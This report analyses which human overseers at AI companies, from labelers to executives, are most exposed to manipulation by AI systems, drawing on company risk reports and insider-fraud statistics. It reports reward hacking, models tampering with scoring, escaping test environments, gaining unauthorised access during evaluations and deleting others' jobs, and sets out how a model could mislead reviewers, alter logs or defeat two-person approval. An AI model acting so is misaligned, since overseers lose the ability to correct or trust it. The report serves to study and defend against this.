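# Which people in AI oversight are most exposed to manipulation by an AI system

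## The people who oversee AI systems, and what makes one of them exposed

In human oversight of AI, people supervise an AI system and have the authority to change what it does. Many people share this work at the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Contractors rate the model's answers, specialists test it, engineers approve code it has written, and a few executives decide whether to release it to the public. An overseer is anyone doing this work whose judgement or approval limits how the company can train, use or release a model.

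Overseers get much of their information about a model from its answers, its descriptions of its own work and its behaviour in tests. A model could therefore weaken their control by misleading them, without breaking into any computer. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argues that human oversight creates its own attack surface, a set of points where an attacker can try to get in. Protecting overseers takes time and money, so a company that cannot protect them all equally needs to know which ones a model could mislead with the most damaging results.

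### From training to release

A new model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. This training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Further training adjusts these numbers. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model outside the company's control.

At this stage the model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, so the company uses labelers, who are often contractors. A labeler typically sees a question with two answers and picks the better one; some labelers also write answers for the model to imitate. The company then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the labelers' choices. In the standard version, the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 +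 e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Once these predictions fit the recorded choices, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Companies also train on automatic tests and on scores from other AI models, so labelers supply only part of the training signal.

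The reward model extends the labelers' judgement to conversations that no labeler will read. If labelers tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the reward model learns to score confidence highly and the main model learns to produce it. A mistake that most labelers share can therefore change how the main model behaves, but a single mistaken rating has almost no effect because there are so many others. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms over eleven months.

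Researchers and engineers approve the work that goes into the model and the systems around it. A reviewer sees a proposed code change, a description of it and some test results, then decides whether to accept it. The model being overseen now often writes these changes. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which cites the company's risk report.

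Much of that code comes from AI agents. An agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop. It receives a goal, produces an action such as a command, gets the result, and continues until the task ends. When monitoring software flags unusual activity by an agent, an on-call engineer or security analyst sees the alert and the logs, sometimes with the agent's own explanation, and decides whether to stop the agent, investigate, or close the alert. Access administrators control what an agent can reach. They range from the help-desk worker who resets a password to the security lead who controls permissions around the model weights, and they see a request and some evidence of who is asking and why.

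Before release, red-teamers and outside evaluators try to make the model misbehave and decide what to report. Among other things, they look for misalignment, which means aims or patterns of behaviour that the model's developers did not intend. Misalignment can be as mundane as flattering users because labelers liked flattery, or as serious as hiding actions from the people who monitor the model. A system card accompanies a release and describes its testing. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited external tests by the evaluation group METR and raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from alignment problems from very low to low.

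Executives and boards see a summary of all this and decide whether, when and in what form to release the model. The form can matter as much as whether the model is released at all. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A decision like this creates many smaller ones for people lower down, who have to judge the applications.

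### Manipulation, persuasion and error

Manipulation is influence that works by misleading, pressuring or exploiting a person instead of giving them good reasons. Philosophers dispute most parts of that definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups the main accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each has trouble with cases that another handles well. If manipulation has to be hidden, then nagging and guilt trips don't count, because they are obvious. The trickery account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the most influential, covers false beliefs and unwarranted emotions but struggles with peer pressure, which can work without anyone believing anything false.

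The definition above counts either trickery or pressure as manipulation. It is similar to that of the philosopher Joel Rudinow, who in 1978 defined manipulation as deception or playing on a person's supposed weakness. Critics object that an "or" does not explain what trickery and pressure have in common. The objection matters little for oversight, because both can lead to approvals that the evidence does not justify. One engineer might approve a change because its description is false, and another because the same request has come back all evening.

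Honest persuasion also changes minds, and overseers should be open to it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes rational persuasion as offering relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaving the person room to reflect. It succeeds only if the evidence survives scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or degrades the person's capacity to reason, and deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is a special case of it. So an analyst who closes an alert because the agent has pointed to a real fault in the monitoring rule has done the job properly. In another common distinction, given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), manipulation works without the person's full awareness or understanding, whereas rational persuasion leads people to endorse their new beliefs authentically.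 Awareness is a useful test for trickery but a weaker one for pressure, since a tired analyst may be fully aware of being pressed for an answer.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever someone's reasoning is under attack, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the person's belief or behaviour changes to their own detriment. This definition of outcome harm fits oversight badly, because a labeler who gives a high rating to a misleading answer loses nothing by it. The harm falls on the people who later use the model, so the outcome to measure here is the wrong decision, regardless of whom it affects.

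Manipulation is harder to tell apart from error than from persuasion, because a false statement looks the same to the reader whether error or manipulation produced it. The two differ in their pattern. Suppose an agent's summaries of its own work sometimes leave out a failed test. If the omissions are random and include both trivial and serious failures, the agent is unreliable. If they cluster where a full account would have blocked approval, the agent is steering the reviewer. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly distinguishes systems that manipulate incidentally, by chance, from systems whose behaviour shows a systematic pattern aimed at an outcome. The distinction matters in practice because random errors are about as likely to annoy a reviewer as to please one, while a manipulative pattern consists of the falsehoods that get past review.

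Manipulation does not require malice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate someone by wanting them to do something and not caring how the influence works, even without being aware of that intention. The encyclopedia also discusses an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps those that produce more of some target behaviour. Such an algorithm could well arrive at influences that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. Philosophers have not settled whether the word applies here. Some reserve it for agents with intentions and call other cases manipulation-like influence, while Michael Klenk's account requires only disregard for whether the influence reveals good reasons to the person. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* favours a functional reading of intent, under which a system has intent if it can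 be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.

Training on ratings closely resembles the website algorithm. Labelers with a few minutes per comparison cannot check every claim, so answers that hide their weak points will tend to win some comparisons they should have lost. The reward model will learn to favor such answers, and training will make them more common, without any plan to deceive anyone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to change them, because its reward depends in some way on what people do, while a system with little power over people will likely have no such incentive. A model may also plan to mislead. The overseer can end up approving the wrong thing in either case, but planned deception is probably harder to defend against, since the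 model could behave differently depending on who is checking.

### What an overseer needs in order to be effective

Human oversight of an AI system is not always effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derives four conditions from it. The person must know enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would achieve (epistemic access). They must have the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects (causal power). They must be able to choose any of the available courses of action and follow it through (self-control). And they must want to do the job for the right ends (fitting intentions). Together, the four conditions are necessary and sufficient for effective oversight, though each comes in degrees and how much is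 enough depends on the setting. The first three also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so the paper describes effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

Ditz and colleagues modelled oversight as if it were a computer application. They listed these four conditions among its assets, alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability, and used a standard catalogue of attacks to work out which asset each attack would damage. Their analysis is theoretical and does not measure how often such attacks succeed, but it shows that different attacks remove different conditions and that each loss looks different in the overseer's work.

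Knowledge is the condition that deception attacks most directly. An engineer reviewing a long code change may rely on the model's clear description of it, especially if the model's last two hundred descriptions were accurate. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, grows with the machine's reliability, since it is rational to direct attention elsewhere when nothing goes wrong. They cite the term "learned carelessness" for the possible result. The engineer still has the authority to reject a harmful change and would want to, but no longer knows enough to recognize it as harmful. Ditz and colleagues add that a model able to alter log files could hide forbidden operations, in which case even a careful reviewer would be reading a false record.

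An outside evaluator can understand a model well and still lack power. If the company has fixed its release date before the findings arrive, the evaluator has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, one that only seems to affect the outcome. A lack of power can weaken the other conditions too. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding is about how participants felt and doesn't show that they also oversaw worse. Still, someone who sees no connection between their work and the outcome has less reason to look carefully.

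An on-call engineer woken at night for the third time in a week is a clear example of loss of self-control. The stop button works and the information is on the screen, but the engineer is too exhausted to concentrate on it easily. Threats can have the same effect. Ditz and colleagues also count overseers as having lost control of their own actions if an intruder or an AI agent logs in with their stolen credentials. That stretches the original definition, since the real overseer may be alert and free to act, but unaware that someone is acting in their name. It does show why access administrators matter, because one wrongly granted credential can let an agent bypass an overseer without having to deceive them.

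An overseer's intentions can drift without malice. Sterz and colleagues illustrate role conflict with a manager who must both hire the best candidates and police the fairness of the hiring software. An executive responsible for both revenue and safety faces a similar conflict just before a release, and will welcome a reassuring summary. For people at the bottom of the hierarchy, the threat is more likely to be a dull or badly designed job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to the design of oversight work and suggests that motivating, satisfying jobs make appropriate intentions more likely. It concedes that design may not stop a person who has conflicting interests or means harm.

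### Four questions about exposure

A company can use the four conditions to judge whether a given overseer can do the job, but not to decide whom to protect first. Ditz and colleagues recommend that anyone applying their method to a real system also estimate how easy each attack is and how much damage it could do. For people in oversight roles, that estimate depends on what the person can change, how often they rely on the model, how readily they accept something false from it, and who would catch the error.

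The first question is how much influence a person has, which can range from giving one rating among millions to deciding whether to release a model to the public. The second is how much contact the person has with the model. This should include indirect contact, such as reading a human colleague's report that began as a model's summary. How readily someone accepts a falsehood depends on the person, but also on time pressure, fatigue and how often the model has been right before. The last question is whether the surrounding organisation has a second person check the decision independently, and whether anyone can reverse it once the mistake is discovered.

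The four answers combine more like a product than a sum, so one low answer can keep overall exposure low. A security lead may have permissions over the model weights but little exposure, if no requests from a model reach them and every action needs a second person's consent. The answers also affect one another. A reviewer who believes that someone downstream will catch mistakes has a reason to check less, and if the person downstream reasons the same way, the two together may check less than one person would alone.

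The most powerful person is not necessarily the most exposed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misled executive does a hundred times as much damage as a misled engineer, but the executive relies on the model's output for four decisions a year and the engineer for a thousand. If both are equally likely to be misled each time, and others are equally likely to catch the mistake, the engineer's expected damage over the year is two and a half times the executive's. If the executive's mistake is a thousand times as bad, the executive's expected damage is four times the engineer's. This calculation also treats many small, recoverable losses as equal to one large, irreversible loss, and a company might reasonably give the irreversible loss more weight.

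Exposure depends on position in the organisation as well as frequency of contact. In Ditz and colleagues' diagram of a generic oversight system, management has the highest level of privilege, followed by the overseers and then the AI system. No line runs from the AI system to management, which learns about the system through the overseers' reports. Real executives are less insulated than that, particularly if they ask a model to condense the reports, but the diagram shows how an AI system could influence management through the overseers, a route that an organisation chart would not show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case of Rudinow's in which a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The psychiatrist on duty sees through the act but has to admit him anyway, because the hospital's rules require it when the police ask. An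 executive who must approve a release if the evaluators have no objection is in the psychiatrist's position, so the person to protect is the evaluator.

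## What company documents show about who can change what

AI companies publish only some of the rules that determine how much one overseer can change. Besides its system cards, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models and safeguards as a whole every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets the rules for approving those reports. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic documents like these, and other companies may divide authority differently. Anthropic is also describing itself in these documents, and its admissions of failure deserve more trust than its reassurances because it has less reason to invent them.

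### Labelers and contract red-teamers

The most detailed public figures on labelers come from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which disclosed that the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. To show the scale of the lapse, Anthropic said that roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) takes the same two figures from the company's document.

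That is an average of 2,660 exchanges per person, or about eight a day. One person makes up 0.002% of the workforce. Individual totals probably vary widely, since some contractors work full time and others try the job for an afternoon.

There can be more exchanges than ratings because, according to The Next Web, the vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model as well as rate a fixed set of answers. A labeler who talks to a model for ten turns and rates only the last answer produces ten exchanges and one rating. Some of the exchanges came from red-teamers, and some from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. When the company later searched the transcripts for harmful biological content, 757 of the 1,197 it flagged as high risk came from its own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. The flagged transcripts are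 not a representative sample, but they show how mixed the work was. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation as only one of Anthropic's sources of training data, along with web crawling, licensed data, data from the company's own products and text that models generate.

The workforce is so large that one labeler's mistakes barely affect training, but mistakes shared by many labelers can change what the model learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labelers prefer a careful answer to a confident but wrong one 60% of the time. If a model fully persuades one labeler in 50,000, that figure falls to 59.998% at worst, and the reward model learns almost exactly the same thing. If the confident style instead persuades a third of the people who would have chosen correctly, the figure falls to 40%. Under the formula given earlier, the careful answer goes from 0.41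 points ahead to 0.41 points behind, so training now pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

The 0.002% figure is also based on the assumption that every labeler works on every subject. If only twenty people rate answers in some technical specialty, each supplies about 5% of the judgements there, and misleading three or four of them could matter. A company that wants to find its most exposed labelers should look for small groups whose ratings have no substitute.

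Outside vendors vetted these workers. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as admitting that many vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less sophisticated people who might seek help with chemical or biological weapons. In a footnote, the company adds that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a red-teaming job at a vendor. Anthropic's staff read the 62 remaining transcripts and a sample of the red-teaming ones, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Better vetting would help against people who arrive with bad intentions, but it would do little for an honest labeler whom a model misleads, because a background check would find nothing wrong.

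Contractors can also reach more than their job requires, so judging them only by their assigned work would understate the leverage of some. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but the access had been open for several weeks. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. In the same month, SiliconANGLE (2026) covered a report that members of an online forum had used Mythos Preview through the credentials of someone at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It is unclear whether the two accounts concern the same event.

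### Outside evaluators

Under Anthropic's policy, an outside evaluator has no vote on whether to release a model. The company says it will work towards regular public review of its Risk Reports, but it commits to a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% on an internal test of diagnosing past research problems would indicate that a model could replace its research staff. Its strongest internal model, called Model 2, scored 62.8%, according to thezvi.

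Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect directors to the company's board, can also ask for an outside review. It had not done so for the August report.

An outside reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and then has 30 days to comment. The chief executive and another senior official have already approved the report by then. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete outside reviews before the board and trust conduct theirs. Until then, a critical review can embarrass the company or change its next decision, but it comes too late to inform the approval. This is close to the pseudo-option that Sterz and colleagues describe, although public criticism has some force even when it is late.

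The policy does more to protect reviewers' independence. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. These rules guard against pressure from the company but are less useful against a false belief that begins with the model, because reviewers depend heavily on what the company provides. METR had unusually good access for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It received a version of Anthropic's February 2026 report with five passages that the public did not see, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But if a model had misled the staff who supplied the answers, METR could have accepted the same false belief unless its own tests exposed it.

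Evaluators have more power over the tests themselves. Cybersecurity testers often work with models that have reduced safeguards, to measure what the models can do. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an evaluation environment run by another organisation had internet access by mistake. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them under agreed practices that include checking before every test that the environment is sealed. If a model convinces an evaluator that the environment is safe, the evaluator could therefore cause harm directly, before anyone reads the findings.

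### Engineers who approve code and training tasks

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in April 2026 humans reviewed some research code and the large majority of nontrivial code used directly for model development or infrastructure before it entered the company's shared codebases. A Claude model also checked proposed changes for common errors, obvious security problems and differences between what a change was said to do and what it did. The last check is the most relevant to manipulation because the simplest way for a model to mislead a reviewer is to describe a change inaccurately. In that check, one Claude model may be judging whether another described its change honestly.

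Claude now writes a large majority of Anthropic's merged code, though Anthropic gives no exact figure. From Anthropic's description of the review process in the August report, thezvi infers that humans no longer conduct most internal code reviews. Anthropic has not confirmed this, and the April rule is evidence against it. The inference could still be correct if the rule changed over the summer. If humans still review everything, they are reading a lot of code that no colleague wrote or can explain to them.

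Engineers also approve the tasks on which a model trains, and one such decision can matter much more than a labeler's rating. In this form of reinforcement learning, software scores the model's attempts at a task, and the task and its scoring software together are called an environment. If the software gives full marks for a faked result, training reinforces cheating on every attempt until somebody removes the environment. In spring 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from rewarding cheating to broken tasks. It reinstated the flagged environments only after repairs.

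In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where a model had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked simulated infrastructure and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several publicly available models behaved as badly. The experiment deliberately concentrated the bad examples, so 80 faulty environments would presumably do less in an ordinary training run, where they would be diluted among many sound ones. Still, a few engineers could approve 80 environments, whereas shifting the training signal through ratings would require many labelers to make the same mistake.

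These mistakes are often reversible if someone notices them in time. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after staff saw signs of cheating. The model had started to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company could restart from before the behaviour appeared because it had saved an earlier version of the model.

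### The people who respond to alerts

On-call engineers and security analysts have a lot of discretion. When Anthropic's staff discover strange behaviour by a model, they report it on the company's internal Slack and weigh several factors before deciding how much effort to spend on it. Anthropic says they are more likely to set up a well-staffed investigation for a major problem than for a rare failure with no obvious path to serious harm. Any company with limited staff has to prioritise in some such way, but doing so gives a lot of influence to whoever first judges whether an incident is serious.

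An investigation at Anthropic may lead staff to undo the model's action, search for similar ones, add new protections and change how they train later models. An analyst who wrongly accepts an innocent explanation and closes the alert may prevent all of this. The harm then depends on whether the behaviour recurs and whether somebody else takes the next case more seriously. Anthropic reports that people do most of the research into incidents and hold at least some of the discussion in person, which limits how much a model can influence the later stages. The first judgement is probably more exposed, since the analyst may have little evidence beyond the logs and the agent's own account.

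Automatic stops limit the damage when an analyst is slow or distracted. Since the July incidents, software in Anthropic's own evaluations has blocked certain actions, ended the task and then alerted a human. The analyst now decides whether to restart the agent after it has stopped, rather than whether to stop it while it is running. A misleading explanation could still persuade someone to restart it, but the analyst has more time to check.

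### Administrators and access to model weights

A second employee must approve any request for access to Anthropic's model weights or other sensitive resources. The rule's stated purpose is to prevent unauthorised access through a single compromised person or account. It appears in the February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) and in the April update. Anthropic withholds some details from the public.

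Two-person approval reduces an administrator's exposure only to the extent that the two people judge independently. Suppose a misleading request has a 10% chance of convincing any one administrator. If two of them examine it independently, the chance that both approve is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the second person trusts the first and signs without looking, the chance remains 10%. It also stays close to 10% if both rely on the same source of information, such as a summary written by the same agent. Workplace evidence is needed to show how well the rule works among real employees.

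The rule covers weights and "other sensitive resources", so its reach depends on what the company counts as sensitive. A password reset may look routine to a help-desk worker but help someone gain access to something important. Requiring two people to approve the final step of access offers less protection if an agent can already act through both approvers' accounts.

Anthropic says that Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls. This makes administrators more important, since a model that cannot break in can get more access only through one of them. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that staff occasionally gave the model relatively sensitive access. Companies would therefore benefit from tracking how often a model's requests reach an administrator, directly or through an engineer using the model.

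Anthropic's security programme is meant to protect the weights against most attackers who do not work for a state and against "unsophisticated insiders". Sophisticated insiders are outside its scope. Anthropic defines them by access rather than skill, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An honest employee with such access could become this kind of insider by acting on a false belief. The two-person rule still applies to that employee's requests, but Anthropic does not claim that its protections are sufficient in such a case.

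Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry once AI can automate research on a large scale, but does not promise to meet it alone. Under this standard, even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe, and the restrictions should apply to the chief executive too.

Over the summer, Anthropic reported that fewer people and automated processes now had permanent access to the systems where it keeps model weights or customer data. It also temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Limiting permanent access leaves fewer people whom a model could usefully mislead, but it may also lead to more requests for temporary access, and so more decisions for the administrators who grant it. If these requests become frequent and are almost always legitimate, the second approver could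 start approving them out of habit.

### Who decides on release

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessments are adequate and on the plans that follow from them. Internal experts draft the Risk Report, colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and the draft goes to these two people with the feedback attached. The board and the trust receive the report and the decision afterwards. The Responsible Scaling Officer is also responsible for approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, which matters because many releases fall between Risk Reports.

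The board and the trust must both give explicit approval in one case, when an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the risk a company adds to what its competitors' models already pose. A company might concede that its model is dangerous but argue that similar models are available elsewhere. Competing companies can all make this argument at the same time, so it is sensible to require more people to agree to it. But the rule depends on someone recognising that the decision relies on this argument. If a draft plays down the absolute risk, the argument becomes unnecessary and the two officials can approve the report without the board or the trust.

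Other people may still notice a mistake. Anthropic promises to share the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. These measures let people object, but they do not require the two decision-makers to wait for objections.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the decision. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework require a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds. Anthropic identifies two officials rather than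 a body. In all three companies, the people with the final say work mainly from assessments that others have prepared. For manipulation, the number of approvers matters less than whether any of them sees evidence that did not pass through the people who drafted those assessments.

Governments can overrule a company's decision. In 2026, a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic responded by shutting both models down for all users, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. So a release that executives approve by mistake may be partly reversible if the model's weights have stayed under the company's control.

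A company can use a model internally without releasing it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than its best public models. Anthropic does use the model internally. According to thezvi, the review before that internal use was much shorter than a review before release and consisted mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. The company began with a limited deployment in places with better controls. A model used internally can write code and help train later models, so the people in those discussions may have had as much influence over future risks as those who decide on a public release. They also had less evidence, because nobody had yet seen the model in everyday use.

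### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. In proportion to the risks, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

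Article 14 also requires a form of two-person approval for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as a face. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though there are exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration and border control. Requiring separate verification directly addresses the problem of independence, unlike a rule that requires only two signatures.

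Article 14 does not cover most of the overseers at an AI company. Labeling, code review and release decisions are parts of developing a general-purpose model, and the Act regulates such models through other articles, which began to apply in August 2025. The duties in those articles include documentation and, for the most capable models, assessing and reducing systemic risks. Article 14 becomes relevant when, for example, someone builds the model into a hiring tool that a recruiter has to oversee.

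The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, including Article 14. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that plans to rely on Article 14 should check which date applies to its system. The bans on certain AI practices have applied since February 2025.

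### Authority on paper and in practice

People with the authority to reject something may still use it badly. When Anthropic's automated checks flagged a training environment in spring 2026, a human had to decide whether the problem was real. In some cases reviewers wrongly dismissed the warning, and the flawed environment stayed in training longer than it should have. Anthropic does not attribute these mistakes to manipulation, but it says environments were arriving faster than its systems could vet them, so the reviewers were probably under pressure. The company has since begun to tighten the criteria for dismissing a warning, which makes the decision depend less on one reviewer's impression.

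Senior people can use their authority properly and still approve an incomplete account. Anthropic's February Risk Report did not treat the human feedback platforms as a source of risk, although the missing filters were already a problem. The Next Web reports that in August the company raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. More signatories on the February report would have helped only if one of them had known about the platforms.

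Models now contribute to these reports directly. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After a 24-minute review, the model called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, but also found part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. In this case the model advised more disclosure, which is a good sign. But a misaligned model might write a similar favourable review, and the people who approve a Risk Report would need some other way to tell the difference.

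Ordinary employees can also pass on more authority than anyone intended. In another incident from the August report, which thezvi describes, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the new agents ran without asking for permission. One apparently deleted other people's jobs by accident, and staff shut it down when they noticed. By approving the task, the employee had given several agents access that nobody had considered separately. A company's list of exposed overseers should therefore include people who can start agents with broad permissions, even if approving access is not part of their job.

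## What records of human insiders show about position and harm

Company documents show who has authority over a model, but not how much harm follows when someone misuses that authority. Fraud examiners, security agencies and universities have collected thousands of cases in which people damaged their own organisations using access they legitimately held. These cases let us compare positions by how often people in those positions appear, how much their organisations lost and how long they went unnoticed.

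### How researchers collect insider cases

A case usually enters a collection after the insider is caught. Researchers read investigation records, trial records or press reports and code each person's job, motive, length of service and punishment into fixed categories they can count. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) does this for 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. The data come from PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, where several coders worked over the years from newspapers, biographies and other open sources. Herbig only compares frequencies, because 209 cases are too few for more sophisticated statistics.

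This method misses everyone who was never caught. Schneier (2005), in *Insider Threats*, complained that a study of computer insiders covered only the attacks somebody noticed, and that a disrupted network is far more noticeable than a theft. Missing cases can distort comparisons between positions as well as totals. If executives hide fraud better than clerks do, a collection of known cases will contain too few executives, and may include mainly those whose losses grew too large to hide.

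The definition of an insider also affects who gets counted. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes how the British government's authority on personnel security, formerly called CPNI, changed its definition in 2023. It used to count only people who exploited their access for unauthorised purposes or intended to. It now counts anyone who has or once had authorised access or knowledge. An employee whom a caller tricked into granting access would not have been an insider under the old definition but is under the new one, along with the rest of the workforce. The US government's wording, which Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* quotes, falls between the two, covering people who use authorised access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly".

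CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* sorts most of the computer-related cases in CPNI's own collection into five groups: helping outsiders to spy through a network, taking out sensitive information, looking up records or corrupting a process, sabotage, and fraud. The groups describe what people did rather than what posts they held. The employee who helps an outsider into the network is the closest match to a misled overseer, since that person mainly provides access.

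### Fraud losses by position

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), compares ranks most directly. ACFE members described 2,402 cases they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, from 143 countries and territories.

| Position | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
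| Managers | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owners and executives | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

An executive's fraud typically costs nine and a half times as much as a staff member's. Executives' frauds last nearly three times as long, and they also cost more per month. Dividing each median loss by the median duration gives roughly $6,000 a month for staff and $21,000 for executives, a little over three times as much. Dividing medians gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that slow detection contributes almost as much to the damage as greater authority does. In staff and managers' frauds, the third most common weakness that examiners blamed was a lack of management review. In executives' frauds it was a poor "tone at the top", which is harder for anyone lower down to correct.

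If each case had cost the median for its rank, executives would account for about half of all losses, though they were responsible for only a sixth of the cases. Their true share could be quite different, because a few enormous frauds dominate the total. The average loss per case was $1,457,000, while the median was $104,000.

The gap between losses from executive fraud and staff fraud is fairly stable. In ACFE's *2020 Report to the Nations*, the median loss was $600,000 for executives and $60,000 for staff, a ratio of ten. ASIS's *Analyzing the Occupational Fraud Problem* (2024) gives a ratio of more than eight for the 2024 edition of the ACFE report.

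The shares of cases don't account for how many people hold each position. If executives were 2% of a workforce and ordinary staff 85% (invented figures), the 2026 shares would make an individual executive about seventeen times as likely as an individual staff member to appear in the collection. Some of that difference could come from selection, since organisations are probably quicker to hire an examiner when the loss is large.

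A ratio of nine or ten is much smaller than the hundredfold difference in the earlier invented example, and even there the engineer's frequent contact with the model outweighed the executive's greater power. If AI oversight worked like fraud, frequency of contact would usually matter more than rank. But a thief can take only as much money as can be hidden in the books, and the harm from wrongly releasing a dangerous model has no such limit. The fraud figures are therefore better evidence that higher-ranking people can do more harm than of how much more they can do.

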